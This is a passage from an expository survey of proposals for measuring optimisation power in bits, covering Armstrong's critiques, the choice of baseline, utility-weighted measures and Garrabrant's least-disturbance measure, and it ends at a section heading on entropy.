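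These replies are right about what the score means, but they don't remove Armstrong's practical worry. An ordering doesn't include how much an outcome matters, so the score can't either. It is just as troubling that a system with a low score may have had a large effect on the world. Yudkowsky described a switch, equally likely to be in either position, that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it correctly takes a single bit. A commenter on his essay imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads on its next flip. It vaporises the coin and then builds a vast structure around a star to power its search for any sign that it was tricked. It scores slightly less than 1 bit, because the chance of the coin not landing heads was about half anyway.

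Armstrong's second critique, in June 2012, dealt with uncertain results. A controller that produces arrangement 8 (3 bits) or arrangement 5 (1 bit) with equal probability averages 2 bits, the same as a controller that always produces arrangement 7. If each arrangement's utility equals its number, the certain 7 is better than the gamble, which is worth 6.5. If the utility of arrangement 8 is raised to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far better. If the utility of arrangement 7 is then raised to ten trillion minus one, the certain outcome becomes almost twice as good as the gamble. Both controllers average 2 bits in all three cases because the ordering of the arrangements stays the same, so the average can't be used to determine which controller's gamble is better.

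Armstrong considered treating every gamble as a separate outcome, with a uniform measure over all possible gambles. Getting arrangement 8 for certain is then a single point with size zero, so its score is infinite. If scores were still averaged, a gamble that gave arrangement 8 with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and otherwise the worst arrangement, would also score infinitely well, although almost every other gamble is better. One reader answered that an infinite score for certainty is harmless, because nothing in the real world is certain, and suggested scoring a gamble by the share of gambles with at least as high an expected utility, instead of averaging. This gives a consistent answer, but it requires a utility function. It also turns the observer's uncertainty into extra outcomes, which he found hard to reconcile with treating probability as a description of what somebody doesn't know.

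Orderings cause a similar problem when we assess a system over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that an ordering lets us pick out, say, the worst or the median state a system passes through, but not an average state. It considers Alex Altair's measure, the number of bits needed to describe how far up the ordering a state is. Bits can be averaged, but Armstrong's two controllers show that the average may still not match anyone's preferences between gambles.

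Armstrong accepted that the score depends on a system's circumstances. A foolish king may score higher than a brilliant peasant, but he didn't consider this a flaw because the aim was to measure how powerful a system actually is. He was more concerned about very ambitious goals. A system that wants to write a brilliant sonnet, and does, scores highly. If the same system wants to write the sonnet in the Andromeda galaxy and can't get there, it scores lower, though it may well be more dangerous with that goal. One reader found this puzzling because a sonnet in Andromeda is a smaller target and should take more bits. Both are right, because the harder goal raises the score if the system achieves it and lowers the score if it fails.

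### Power and effort

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally weighted worlds, and the world with the taco ranks halfway up. Pressing the first button scores 100 bits and pressing the second scores 1 bit, although both take the same effort.

One reply is to weight each world by its probability. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so it should score higher in the desert. The reader who proposed the buttons had considered this, but thought that finding the right probabilities was most of the problem, since it amounts to working out which things are easy and which are hard.

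Yudkowsky's version for plans also narrows the gap. If the only plans are to press one button or the other, pressing the better button scores 1 bit because it ranks first of two, and pressing the other scores zero. Most of the improbability then comes from the existence of such a button, which somebody presumably had to build. One bit seems the right score for the person who presses it, though the score depends on which plans we count as available.

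Yudkowsky answered a similar objection in 2008. A commenter compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest peak in a mountain range. If the two landscapes are the same size and their highest points are equally rare, reaching either one earns the same score. But a simple method that always goes uphill will reach the top of the single hill, and may get stuck on a minor peak in the mountain range. Yudkowsky replied that the objection was about search effort, which depends on the searcher. A problem that is easy for a human designer may be hard for natural selection, and he wanted a score that didn't depend on any particular way of searching.

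Another commenter, Toby, proposed two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, all neighbouring bits must match, so only all zeros and all ones pass, and the task scores 9,999,999 bits. The second requires a music file that sounds pleasant. Many more files would pass, so it scores lower, yet writing music seems much harder than printing zeros. Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy only because people can see at once that a short program solves it. It would be the harder task for someone who tried outputs at random and learned only whether each one passed. He therefore thought that how impressive a solution seems to people should be defined separately, with optimisation as one part of the definition.

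A reply to Armstrong's first post makes the same point with two problems from computing. One is subtraction, which means finding y in x + y = z when given x and z. The other is finding values that make a complicated logical formula true, which nobody knows how to do quickly in every case. If we choose examples of each that a random guess is equally likely to solve, a correct answer to either gets the same score. A pocket calculator would therefore score as high as a machine that could solve some of the hardest problems in computing.

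A participant in the same discussion offered part of the answer, arguing that a score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and the time it has, and not to an abstract algorithm. A calculator given the logical formula would produce no answer and score zero. This separates the two machines only if we also test them on the harder problem. On subtraction alone they still tie, and if we don't count time, a program that tries every possible answer ties with them too.

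A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished optimisation power from effort. *Power* is a mind's observable effect on the world, whatever goes on inside it. *Effort* is closer to the amount of computation used, for example the number of rounds of search multiplied by the computation in each round, and it depends heavily on the method. The two buttons take the same effort but give different amounts of power. Neither power nor effort is the same as intelligence. Another commenter pointed out that a village idiot who learned the password to an enormous abandoned bank account could bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein could.

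## What would have happened without the optimiser

A score in bits compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened, so it always involves a baseline. Even a plain count of outcomes has one, because it treats every outcome on the list as equally likely. That baseline can be badly wrong, as a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* showed with an imagined list. The laws of physics hold in the best outcome on the list and fail in a different way in each of the others. If there are 1,023 ways of failing, a stone lying on the ground scores 10 bits, although physics would have held whatever the stone did.

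Where nothing like the greenhouse wind makes the outcomes equally likely, the baseline has to come from somewhere else.

### Candidates for the baseline

One possible baseline is what an observer would expect if there were no optimisers at all. Yudkowsky assumes this baseline in *Measuring Optimization Power* when he interprets the score as surprise. A summary from the LessWrong wiki, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), instead defines the score by how improbable the result would be if the particular process being measured were absent. The two baselines can give very different scores. A person in a city can get a taco with little effort because other people run taco stands. Without any optimisers, there would be no stands or cooks, and a taco in the city would be as improbable as one in a desert. Most of the score would then reflect other people's work, so measuring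 one person's contribution requires a baseline that leaves the other optimisers in place.

Another possible baseline is the result of a default action, such as doing nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows either this or the observer's beliefs before the system acts. Its sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), accepts either the state before optimising or a world without optimising. The choice matters whenever things change by themselves, because a system that stops a good situation from getting worse scores 0 if the baseline is the earlier situation. Suppose the greenhouse vents are at arrangement 8 at both dusk and dawn. The score is 0 compared with dusk, but 3 bits compared with what the wind would have done overnight.

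"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. It works well as a baseline in a commenter's example of two people who each end up with $1,000,000, one who started with $1,000 and one who already had the million and left it alone. The second person scores about zero, which seems right. But for a driver on a motorway, doing nothing could mean letting go of the wheel or carrying on as before, and staying on the road counts as an achievement only if the baseline is letting go.

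A third approach is to remove the system and see what happens. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a participant imagined a robot that tidies a room. Its owner believes that without the robot the room would end up tidy with probability 1/2048, so a tidy room scores 11 bits. The owner could test this belief by setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without. This is a causal intervention because it changes only whether the robot is there. Just observing rooms that have no robot would be misleading, since many of their owners tidy the rooms themselves.

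Removing a system often means deciding what takes its place. An engineer might compare a controller with one that follows a fixed schedule and ignores its sensors. People also make such comparisons without noticing. Yudkowsky pointed out that a solution obvious to a human seems probable, and therefore unimpressive, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. He thought many people in 2008 saw no progress in AI partly because they were comparing machines with solutions obvious to a human, and the machines often did worse.

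### One result under several baselines

Suppose someone ranks having a taco for lunch above not having one, and gets a taco. In a city where she would have ended up with one anyway with probability 1/4, she scores 2 bits. In a desert where that probability is 1/1024, she scores 10 bits. Other baselines give other scores for the same lunch:

| Baseline | Probability of a taco | Score |
|---|---|---|
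| Plain count of two outcomes, taco or no taco | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| City, she makes no effort to get one | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| City, she follows her usual routine of lunch at a taco stand | 15/16 | 0.09 bits |
| Desert, she makes no effort to get one | 1/1024 | 10 bits |

The commenter who raised the taco example found it odd that the score could depend so heavily on the environment. This dependence makes more sense if the score measures how much a person changed what was going to happen, because she changed it more in the desert. But it would be a poor measure of her skill. The table shows why two scores are comparable only if they use the same kind of baseline.

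Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, describes a rocket carrying rock samples from an imaginary planet back to Earth. An observer who knows nothing about the rocket might think the samples equally likely to end up anywhere in the region of space that contains both planets. Someone who knows how much energy the fuel will release could consider only outcomes that release that much, and someone who also knows the launch site could consider only the orbits that pass through it. The samples' arrival on Earth becomes less surprising as the observer takes more about the rocket for granted, so the score falls. Altair accepts that there isn't always an objective way to choose between such baselines, and that the choice depends on what one wants to measure against.

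### Whether the score is a fact about the world

Garrett Baker, another participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, objected to any measure that depends on somebody's probabilities. He thought this seemed to imply that learning how an agent works makes its results less optimised. For example, a programmer who writes an optimisation algorithm, and therefore knows where it will end up, would not count as having written an optimisation algorithm.

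Altair replied that this misreads the measure. The observer only has to work out how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, without believing that there is none. She can do this however well she understands the optimiser. The result is of course no longer surprising once she takes the optimiser into account.

Baker answered that nothing would count as an optimiser to someone who knows everything. He compared the measure to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, which would be a strange foundation for atomic theory.

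The tidying robot is a counterexample to the charge as stated. If the owner becomes surer that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot, and lowers the probability of a tidy room from 1/2048 to about one in a million, the robot's score rises from 11 bits to 20. Knowing about the robot makes it less surprising that the room is in fact tidy, but the score can rise or fall as the owner learns more about what would have happened without the robot.

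Complete knowledge causes a different problem, though. Suppose the world is deterministic and an observer knows exactly how the room would have ended up without the robot. If it would have been tidy anyway, the robot scores zero. If not, the baseline probability of a tidy room is zero and the score is infinite. The same happens with any ranking, because the baseline assigns all its probability to a single outcome, which is either at least as good as the actual one or worse. The observer can still learn from the score whether the robot made things better, but nothing more. A finite score above zero requires a baseline that spreads probability over more than one outcome, so somebody has to decide what to leave uncertain.

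Someone running an experiment still has to make that decision. Exact repetitions of the room without the robot would all end the same way, so getting a figure like 1/2048 requires thousands of trials in which something varies, perhaps the draughts or the visitors. The experimenter has to choose what varies and by how much.

This supports the reader with the two buttons, who told Altair that constructing the default distribution is "the entire problem". The same reader saw a parallel in thermodynamics, where treating entropy as our uncertainty about a system seems to force us to say that ice cubes melt because we become more uncertain about them. One reply was that an ice cube has a shorter complete description than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anybody knows, and that optimisation might likewise mean shortening the description of a system's state. The person who suggested this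 was still working out the mathematics. The proposal would also need a link to the ranking, since a burnt-out greenhouse may be simpler to describe than a thriving one.

Another commenter in the discussion defended the baseline, arguing that any measure that tried to do without one would turn out to be equivalent to some choice of baseline "while pretending it is 'objective'". That seems right. Similarly, a passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and both are facts. If the gardener has recorded where the wind left the vents on a thousand nights, the controller's score relative to that record is just as factual. But for a result that happened once, in circumstances nobody can repeat, the baseline is usually somebody's estimate, and the score is no more objective than that estimate.

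Yudkowsky had already conceded part of Baker's point. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he wrote that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as having aims, because it could model our brains like the moving parts of a machine. Whether it is *useful* to call something an optimiser therefore depends on the observer's abilities, but that mind could still calculate what would have happened without us.

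### The friend driving to the airport

To calculate what would have happened without the optimiser, we need to know what to leave out. Altair's imaginary planet also has large craters, hidden under fog. Probes that land there roll a long way and gather in the same few places, which surprises an observer who doesn't know about the craters. To attribute this to a crater, the observer has to compare the landscape with one that lacks the crater, and so must already have identified it.

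Abram Demski's *Meaning and Agency* (2023) illustrates this difficulty with an example from Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A visitor to a distant city gets a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. The visitor doesn't know the streets and can't predict which way the friend will go at any intersection. Yet he confidently predicts that they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and took completely different turns.

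To score the friend, Demski suggests ranking outcomes by how soon the car arrives, and using a baseline in which the friend turns at random. Suppose for simplicity that only arriving in time for the flight matters. Suppose also that the drive has ten intersections with three choices at each, and that 8 of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of turns get there in time. Random turning then succeeds with probability 8/59,049, so arriving in time scores about 12.8 bits.

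But this baseline differs from what the visitor believes. He may consider all 59,049 sequences equally likely and still be 99% sure of catching his flight, because he expects the friend to take the right turns, whichever those are. If he used these beliefs as the baseline, the friend would score only about 0.01 bits. He therefore has to leave out of the baseline that the friend knows the way and wants to get there, but keep what he knows about the streets, the car and the time of the flight.

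It isn't obvious how much about the agent to forget. Removing the friend altogether leaves the car parked outside the house, and the score is enormous. Replacing the friend with a stranger who follows the road signs and arrives in time on half of the trips gives a score of 1 bit. Demski grants that the right choice is clear in many cases, but he suspects that a general method would need an "agency detector", because one has to identify the agent's boundary in order to forget the agent selectively. He concludes that the score can be used to check where the agents are after the fact, but not to find them in the first place.

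### Checking a known optimiser and finding an unknown one

Altair defended the deletion in the comments on Demski's essay, arguing that people seem able to imagine a typical person in a friend's place and learn something about the friend from the comparison. He also described a case that needs no deletion, in which someone climbs a hill expecting natural forest and finds a grid of suburban houses. The walker's actual beliefs included no optimiser on that hill, so they can serve as the baseline, and the surprise reveals an optimiser. This is a good counterexample to the claim that the score can never detect an optimiser, but it works only for optimisers the observer hadn't already allowed for. Demski agreed that people can make these comparisons, but remained sceptical that anyone could formalise the deletion satisfactorily without first detecting the agent.

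*Draft: The optimization toolbox* (Altair, 2023) compares a system's path with the paths it could have taken. It defines "counterfactual optimisation" as the number of bits a system gains over time minus the average gain over a set of starting conditions. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl scores low on this measure, because a ball starting almost anywhere in the bowl would do the same.

A thermostat that brings a room to 20 °C from any starting temperature produces the same outcome from every start. If the set of starting conditions varies only the room's temperature, the thermostat's scores average exactly zero, however good it is, because each score is a difference from the average. For the thermostat to score well, the set has to include conditions in which it is broken or missing. One could include every possible arrangement of the atoms in the room, few of which contain a working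 thermostat. This removes the need to separate the thermostat from its surroundings, but requires someone to assign a probability to every arrangement. Altair accepts this requirement because he thinks optimisation is only meaningful relative to some expectation.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) uses the reliability that cancels out in the average to define optimisation as a system's tendency towards a small set of states from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances. Altair credited Flint with the averaging idea. Demski pointed out that Flint makes no such comparison, though he agreed that Flint's definition needs no baseline with the agent removed. Demski's own alternative also avoids removing the agent. In it, the visitor asks whether he would copy the friend's turns if he wanted to reach the airport himself.

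Removal can also help locate an optimiser. *The optimization toolbox* suggests trying this in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. We take a board that reliably moves up some ranking, change a few cells, run it again, and see whether the improvement disappears. If it does, the optimiser is probably in those cells. This test can give false alarms, because changing some blank cells might create a moving pattern that crosses the board and destroys the optimiser. Altair hopes that changing one cell at a time will avoid most of these. The procedure requires a ranking and a board already known to optimise, so like the airport score it is mainly a tool for studying a known optimiser.

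Evolution is harder to locate in this way. If somebody destroyed all life in any one square mile of the Earth, the surrounding life would eventually fill it again, so no single region contains the optimiser. A biologist who wants a baseline for natural selection can instead remove the process and keep every organism, by supposing that survival and reproduction don't depend on inherited traits. But to do this, the biologist has to know already how selection works.

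## Adding utilities, and which properties a measure can have at once

Even when everyone agrees on the baseline, the score in bits depends only on how the outcomes rank. Suppose the gardener's season can end with no crop, a decent crop or an excellent crop, each equally likely if she does nothing. A decent crop is the second best of three, so it scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, whether it is almost as good as an excellent crop or hardly better than none. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, thought it should score higher when it is almost as good as an excellent crop.

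Alex Altair made a similar complaint in 2012, in *mathematical measures of optimization power*. He imagined two optimisers that reach equally good outcomes, each with the same probability of doing better under the baseline. The first missed only slight improvements, while the second missed enormous ones. Both get the same score in bits, though the first seems more impressive. Similarly, an optimiser that avoids disasters seems more impressive than one that avoids only small disappointments, but its score is no higher.

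Utilities contain the missing information, but their zero and unit are arbitrary. If shifting or rescaling the utilities changes a score, that score partly measures the choice of scale.

### Six requirements and a counterexample

In a sequel published in August 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed what they wanted from a measure and asked whether anything could satisfy the whole list. Their measure has three inputs: the baseline distribution, the distribution that an action produces, and a utility function. They had six formal requirements:

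1. *Continuity*: small changes in the inputs never make the score jump.
2. *Scaling*: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. *Shift*: adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
4. *Zero*: an action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
5. *Monotonicity*: if one action gives higher expected utility than another, it scores higher.
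6. *Linearity*: if a coin decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

Linearity lets us score each outcome separately and then average, just as entropy is the average of the bits that individual outcomes carry. A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure be interesting and not weird. It should lead to insights that are hard to get from expected utility directly, and it shouldn't depend heavily on outcomes that can't happen.

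One reader questioned the zero and monotonicity requirements. For somebody who wants money, a menial job may pay more than robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it, yet the robbery could well take more optimisation. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation, and a difficult robbery that brings in little isn't very useful. Both intuitions are reasonable, but the first is about how hard a result is to achieve and the second is about how well it serves the goal. The monotonicity requirement commits the measure to the second.

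The original score in bits fails this requirement, as MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel showed with an example that has three outcomes. A gardener can end up with no crop, a decent crop or an excellent crop, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 respectively. If she does nothing, her expected utility is 7/3, or about 2.33. A safe method guarantees a decent crop, so its expected utility is 3. A risky method gives no crop or an excellent one with equal probability, so its expected utility is 2.

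The safe method scores 0.58 bits. The risky method scores 0 bits half the time and 1.58 bits the other half, an average of 0.79. Doing nothing averages 0.72 bits. The score therefore ranks the risky method first, doing nothing second and the safe method last, which is the reverse of the right order.

The score also fails continuity. Suppose the gardener comes to like decent crops more, so that the utility of a decent crop rises gradually from 3 to 4. The score of an excellent crop stays at 1.58 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops to 0.58 bits. The score does satisfy scaling and shift, because it uses only the ranking of outcomes, and linearity, because we average it over outcomes.

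### Why the six leave only expected utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's Proposition 1 states that a measure meets all six requirements only if it is the expectation of a normalised utility function. One can write this as

score = (E_a[u] − E_p[u]) / s

Here E_a[u] is the expected utility with the action and E_p[u] is that under the baseline. The scale s is positive and can depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on the action. It could be, for example, the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes, which is 4 for the gardener. The safe method then scores 0.17 and the risky one −0.08.

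The proof starts with linearity. Any distribution is a mixture of certain outcomes, so its score is the average of the scores of those outcomes. By monotonicity, these averages must rank all gambles in the same order as expected utility does. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, so the score of an outcome x is u(x)/s plus a constant. The baseline must score zero, which fixes the constant at −E_p[u]/s. By scaling and shift, doubling the utilities must double s, and adding a constant to them must leave s unchanged. By continuity, s must vary without jumps. Conversely, any formula of this form satisfies all six requirements.

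We have to make one technical exception for somebody who is indifferent between all outcomes, because no measure can be continuous there. If we shrink the gardener's utilities steadily towards zero, the scaling requirement keeps the safe method's score constant. But when the utilities reach zero, all the outcomes are equally good, so the score has to drop to zero.

For a given baseline and goal, s is a constant, so ranking actions by such a measure is the same as ranking them by expected utility. The choice of s matters only when we compare achievements across goals or baselines. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel called their result "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can meet the six requirements and also be interesting. They didn't claim a proof, because some subtle choice of s might still be useful.

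A commenter on Altair's 2012 essay had already suggested a measure of this form. It takes the expected utility of what an agent does, subtracts the average over everything the agent could have done, and divides by the standard deviation of those expected utilities. The result is the number of standard deviations by which the agent beat a random choice. The score is easy to interpret and works across different goals, but it depends on which options somebody lists, so adding a hundred useless options changes the score of the same action.

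### Earlier attempts to include utilities

Altair's own proposal in 2012 was about how expected utility changes over time. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant optimisation power to produce exponential growth, because he thought optimisers naturally improve themselves and get better and better returns. His tentative formula divides the rate of change of expected utility by its absolute size. For a single action this becomes

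score = (E_a[u] − E_p[u]) / |E_p[u]|

The safe method then scores 0.29 and the risky one −0.14, which is the right order. But adding 10 to every utility shrinks the scores to 0.05 and −0.03. Subtracting 7/3 instead makes the baseline's expected utility zero, and the formula is then undefined. The formula therefore fails the shift requirement, and it also fails continuity where the baseline's expected utility is zero.

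Altair argued in defence that the zero of utility may not be arbitrary. An optimiser with no resources can't do anything, so having no resources could count as zero utility. But this gives a natural zero only for resources, not for goals, since a system whose goal is to be shut down and dismantled would rank having no resources near the top. Another commenter doubted the requirement of exponential growth, since utility would grow exponentially only if optimisation power were itself increasing, and preferred the plain rate of change. That rate stays the same when a constant is added to utility, but changes when utility is multiplied by a constant.

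MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to keep the bits and weight each outcome by its utility. They measured utilities from the worst outcome, and asked what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one:

OP(x) = −log₂( Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_worst) over outcomes y at least as good as x / Σ p(y)(u(y) − u_worst) over all outcomes )

An excellent crop supplies 4/7 of the gardener's baseline utility, so it scores 0.81 bits. A decent crop scores 0, because decent and excellent crops together supply all of it. The safe method therefore scores 0 and the risky one 0.40, which is still the wrong order in the case that motivated the formula. The second best of three outcomes always scores 0 on this formula, however good it is, because the worst outcome never supplies any utility.

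They rejected it for a different reason, arguing that someone could make the score as low as they liked by adding an imaginary outcome with zero probability and a hugely negative utility. Adding such an outcome actually raises the score. If we add an impossible outcome with utility −1,000, the score of an excellent crop rises from 0.81 to 1.58 bits and that of a decent crop from 0 to 0.58 bits, which match their scores under the original measure. The differences between real crops are negligible next to the imaginary disaster, so only their ranking still counts. A corrected version of the objection therefore still holds, because an outcome that can't happen removes the information that the formula was meant to add.

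A very good outcome drives the score towards zero. If an excellent crop has a utility of 4,000 instead of 4, it supplies 99.9% of the baseline's expected utility, and a gardener who achieves it scores about 0.001 bits.

### Utility as description length

John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2021) connected utilities with bits in another way. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, he described optimising as shortening the description of the world in a particular code. A good code gives short descriptions to whatever is likely under a chosen model. If a house is more likely than a pile of lumber under that model, the house has a shorter description, so a builder who turns the lumber into a house shortens the description of the world.

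Every utility function yields a model of this kind. In base 2, the model gives outcome x the probability

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y)

with the sum over all outcomes y. The description of x then takes log₂(1/q(x)) bits, so each extra unit of utility makes it one bit shorter. The gardener's three outcomes take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The average is 2.31 bits if she does nothing, 1.64 with the safe method and 2.64 with the risky one. The safe method thus saves 0.67 bits and the risky one costs 0.33, and these are exactly the changes in expected utility.

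Wentworth pointed out that the average length is the entropy of the actual distribution plus its KL divergence from the model. An optimiser can therefore reduce the average length by making the world more predictable or more like the model. The gardener's two methods have the same divergence from the model, 1.64 bits. The risky method does worse only because its result is less predictable, with an entropy of 1 bit instead of 0.

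This is an elegant way to think about utility, but it doesn't provide a natural unit for optimisation. If we double the gardener's utilities, her preferences stay the same, but the safe method saves 1.33 bits instead of 0.67. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel concluded that the extra bits are just units of utility.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay, localdeity, objected that saving bits need not correspond to gaining utility. Imagine a world that takes 100 bits to describe, in which a random quarter of the states have utility 0 and the rest have utility 1. Specifying one of the good states takes 99.58 bits, so guaranteeing a good state saves only 0.42 bits, however much better the good states are. The count is right, but the saving under Wentworth's code is the rise in expected utility, not the reduction in the number of possible states. Here expected utility rises from 0.75 to 1, so the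 code saves 0.25 bits. If good states had utility 10, it would save 2.5 bits.

Daniel Kokotajlo also objected that a utility such as the number of paperclips has no upper limit, whereas a description can't be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth replied that in such cases every description is infinitely long, but that we can still calculate how much longer one is than another. So here too, only differences between outcomes are meaningful.

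### The least disturbance

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up linearity. His measure needs a notion of *disturbance*, meaning how much an action changes the world regardless of any goal. The score is the smallest disturbance that could have achieved a result at least as good. With KL divergence as the disturbance, p as the baseline and p_a as the distribution the action produces, it is

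score = the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_a[u]

The gardener's safe method raises her expected utility to 3. The distribution closest to the baseline that does equally well gives no crop a probability of 1/6, a decent crop 1/3 and an excellent crop 1/2. Its divergence is

(1/3)(log₂ 2 + log₂ 1 + log₂(2/3)) = 0.14 bits

The safe method changes the world much more than this, because it rules out two of the three outcomes. Garrabrant's measure excludes the extra change as wasted motion.

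If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest disturbance that would restore expected utility to its baseline level. For the risky method, the smallest such disturbance changes the probabilities of no crop and an excellent crop from 1/2 each to 5/12 and 7/12. Its size is ½[log₂(6/5) + log₂(6/7)], or about 0.02 bits, so the risky method scores −0.02.

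Here are all the scores for the gardener, with the formal requirements that each measure fails:

| Measure | Safe method | Doing nothing | Risky method | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score in bits | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.79 | Continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Bits weighted by utility | 0 | 0.27 | 0.40 | Continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Altair's formula of 2012 | 0.29 | 0 | −0.14 | Shift; continuity where the baseline's utility is zero |
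| Bits saved in Wentworth's code | 0.67 | 0 | −0.33 | Scaling |
| Change in expected utility, divided by best minus worst | 0.17 | 0 | −0.08 | None |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | 0.14 | 0 | −0.02 | Linearity |

Garrabrant's measure is not linear. Suppose there are two outcomes, equally likely under the baseline. Raising the probability of the better one to 7/8 scores 0.60 bits. Raising it to 3/4 is two thirds of that increase, so a linear measure would give 0.40 bits, but Garrabrant's gives 0.21. The measure therefore can't be calculated by scoring each outcome and averaging the scores. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compared this to having entropy without information, and thought it acceptable for anyone not attached to the analogy with information theory.

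They found the measure interesting and not obviously weird, but it has two odd features. First, an action that guarantees an excellent crop gets an infinite score, because only a distribution that makes that crop certain can match it, and the divergence from the baseline to such a distribution is infinite. Second, adding an impossible outcome can sharply lower the score. If we add an impossible crop with a utility of one million, a distribution that gives it less than one chance in a million can have an expected utility of 3, so the safe method's score falls from 0.14 bits to less than a millionth of a bit.

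Swapping the two distributions in the divergence removes both problems. A guaranteed excellent crop then scores 1.58 bits, as it did originally, and impossible outcomes no longer matter. But an action that guarantees the worst outcome scores minus infinity, because no finite disturbance can repair it.

### Whether optimisation needs utilities

By 2023 Altair had come to think that optimisation doesn't involve utilities. In a comment under *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, he explained that in his framework one state can be better or worse than another, but "how bad" a state is has no meaning. He had never needed to put weights on the ordering in his work on the subject, and he thought only agents need them, because agents have to choose between gambles.

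He also considered only deterministic systems, where each starting state leads to a single sequence of later ones. The gardener's counterexample can't arise there, because it requires an action with more than one possible result. If optimisation concerns orderings alone, the original score's failure to follow expected utility is not much of a defect.

In reply, somebody suggested that even a process without a mind might have weights. If a ball rolling down a hill ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and ten times as often as in a small one, perhaps those frequencies could define something like a utility function. But the same person pointed out that it is circular to derive a system's utilities from its typical behaviour and then use them to measure how well it optimises.

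The case for orderings is weaker when results are uncertain. An ordering can't rank gambles, and the average score in bits can rank them wrongly, as it did with the gardener's two methods.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* adds that averaging these bits and summing them over time already treats them as a reward to maximise. It concludes that the ordering may not be a useful foundation, because nearly all interesting environments are uncertain in practice. This is a strong objection to comparing agents by orderings alone, but it doesn't affect the simpler question of whether a known sequence of states moved up a ranking. *Order-theoretic optimization*, which defends the approach, makes the same distinction and grants that comparing how strongly two systems optimise typically requires a probability measure, or even a utility function.

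### Adding up successive acts

Most achievements take many steps, but these measures have no agreed rule for combining the scores of successive steps. In information theory, the bits of independent events add up. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought something similar should hold for optimisation. They considered this the most promising direction for further work, though they didn't plan to pursue it.

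In general, the original scores of two separate systems don't sum to the score of the pair. Suppose two separate greenhouses, each with eight equally likely arrangements, both end the night at arrangement 7. Each scores 2 bits. If the owner ranks the pair by the sum of the two arrangement numbers, 6 of the 64 combinations are at least as good, so the pair scores 3.42 bits rather than 4. The pair's score depends on how she trades one greenhouse off against the other, which the two separate rankings don't determine.

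MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggested a possible rule for a single goal. If one act changes the distribution from p₁ to p₂ and another changes it from p₂ to p₃, their scores should add up to the score for going straight from p₁ to p₃. Garrabrant's measure breaks this rule. Raising the probability of the better of two outcomes from 1/2 to 3/4 scores 0.21 bits, and raising it from 3/4 to 7/8 scores another 0.08, for a total of 0.29 bits. Going straight from 1/2 to 7/8 scores 0.60 bits.

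A measure that meets the six requirements satisfies the rule only if the divisor s is the same whether we start from p₁ or from p₂, so s can't depend on the baseline. This allows dividing by the difference between the best and worst utilities, but rules out dividing by the standard deviation of the baseline's utilities. The rule therefore excludes many of the subtle choices of s that might have made such a measure interesting.

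Altair's *relative optimisation*, in *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, adds up automatically because it is the score of a later state minus the score of an earlier one. It can handle investment, where a system accepts worse states for a while to reach much better ones. A rule that every state must be at least as good as the one before would exclude such systems. But relative optimisation counts an improvement when the state gets better, not when the system takes the action that caused it. If the gardener sows in March and her ranking depends only on ripe fruit, all the bits are counted in late summer.

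Instead of adding utilities, one could look only at the final state. Altair preferred this because the final state already includes whatever still matters about the earlier ones, such as an agent's memories. But this requires deciding when the process ends. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* finds no natural choice for a system that runs indefinitely, since somebody must also pick the time limit or the test for whether the system has settled down.

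Decision theory does have rules for sequences of decisions, such as Ortega's (2015) extension of an account of single decisions, which includes averaging over chance events and preparing for the worst as limiting cases. But these rules are for choosing a plan, and they don't settle how to divide credit among acts already taken. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a later paper by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), also concerns a different quantity, how far behaviour is directed at a goal. Its measure can take a known utility function as input and provably meets several requirements of its own.

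## Information, entropy and the limits on optimisation

If physical systems can optimise whether or not they have minds, physical laws might limit optimisation. The obvious candidate is the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. Optimising often means making an uncertain thing certain, which lowers its entropy, so the law should require a compensating rise in entropy elsewhere.

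### The cost of setting a switch

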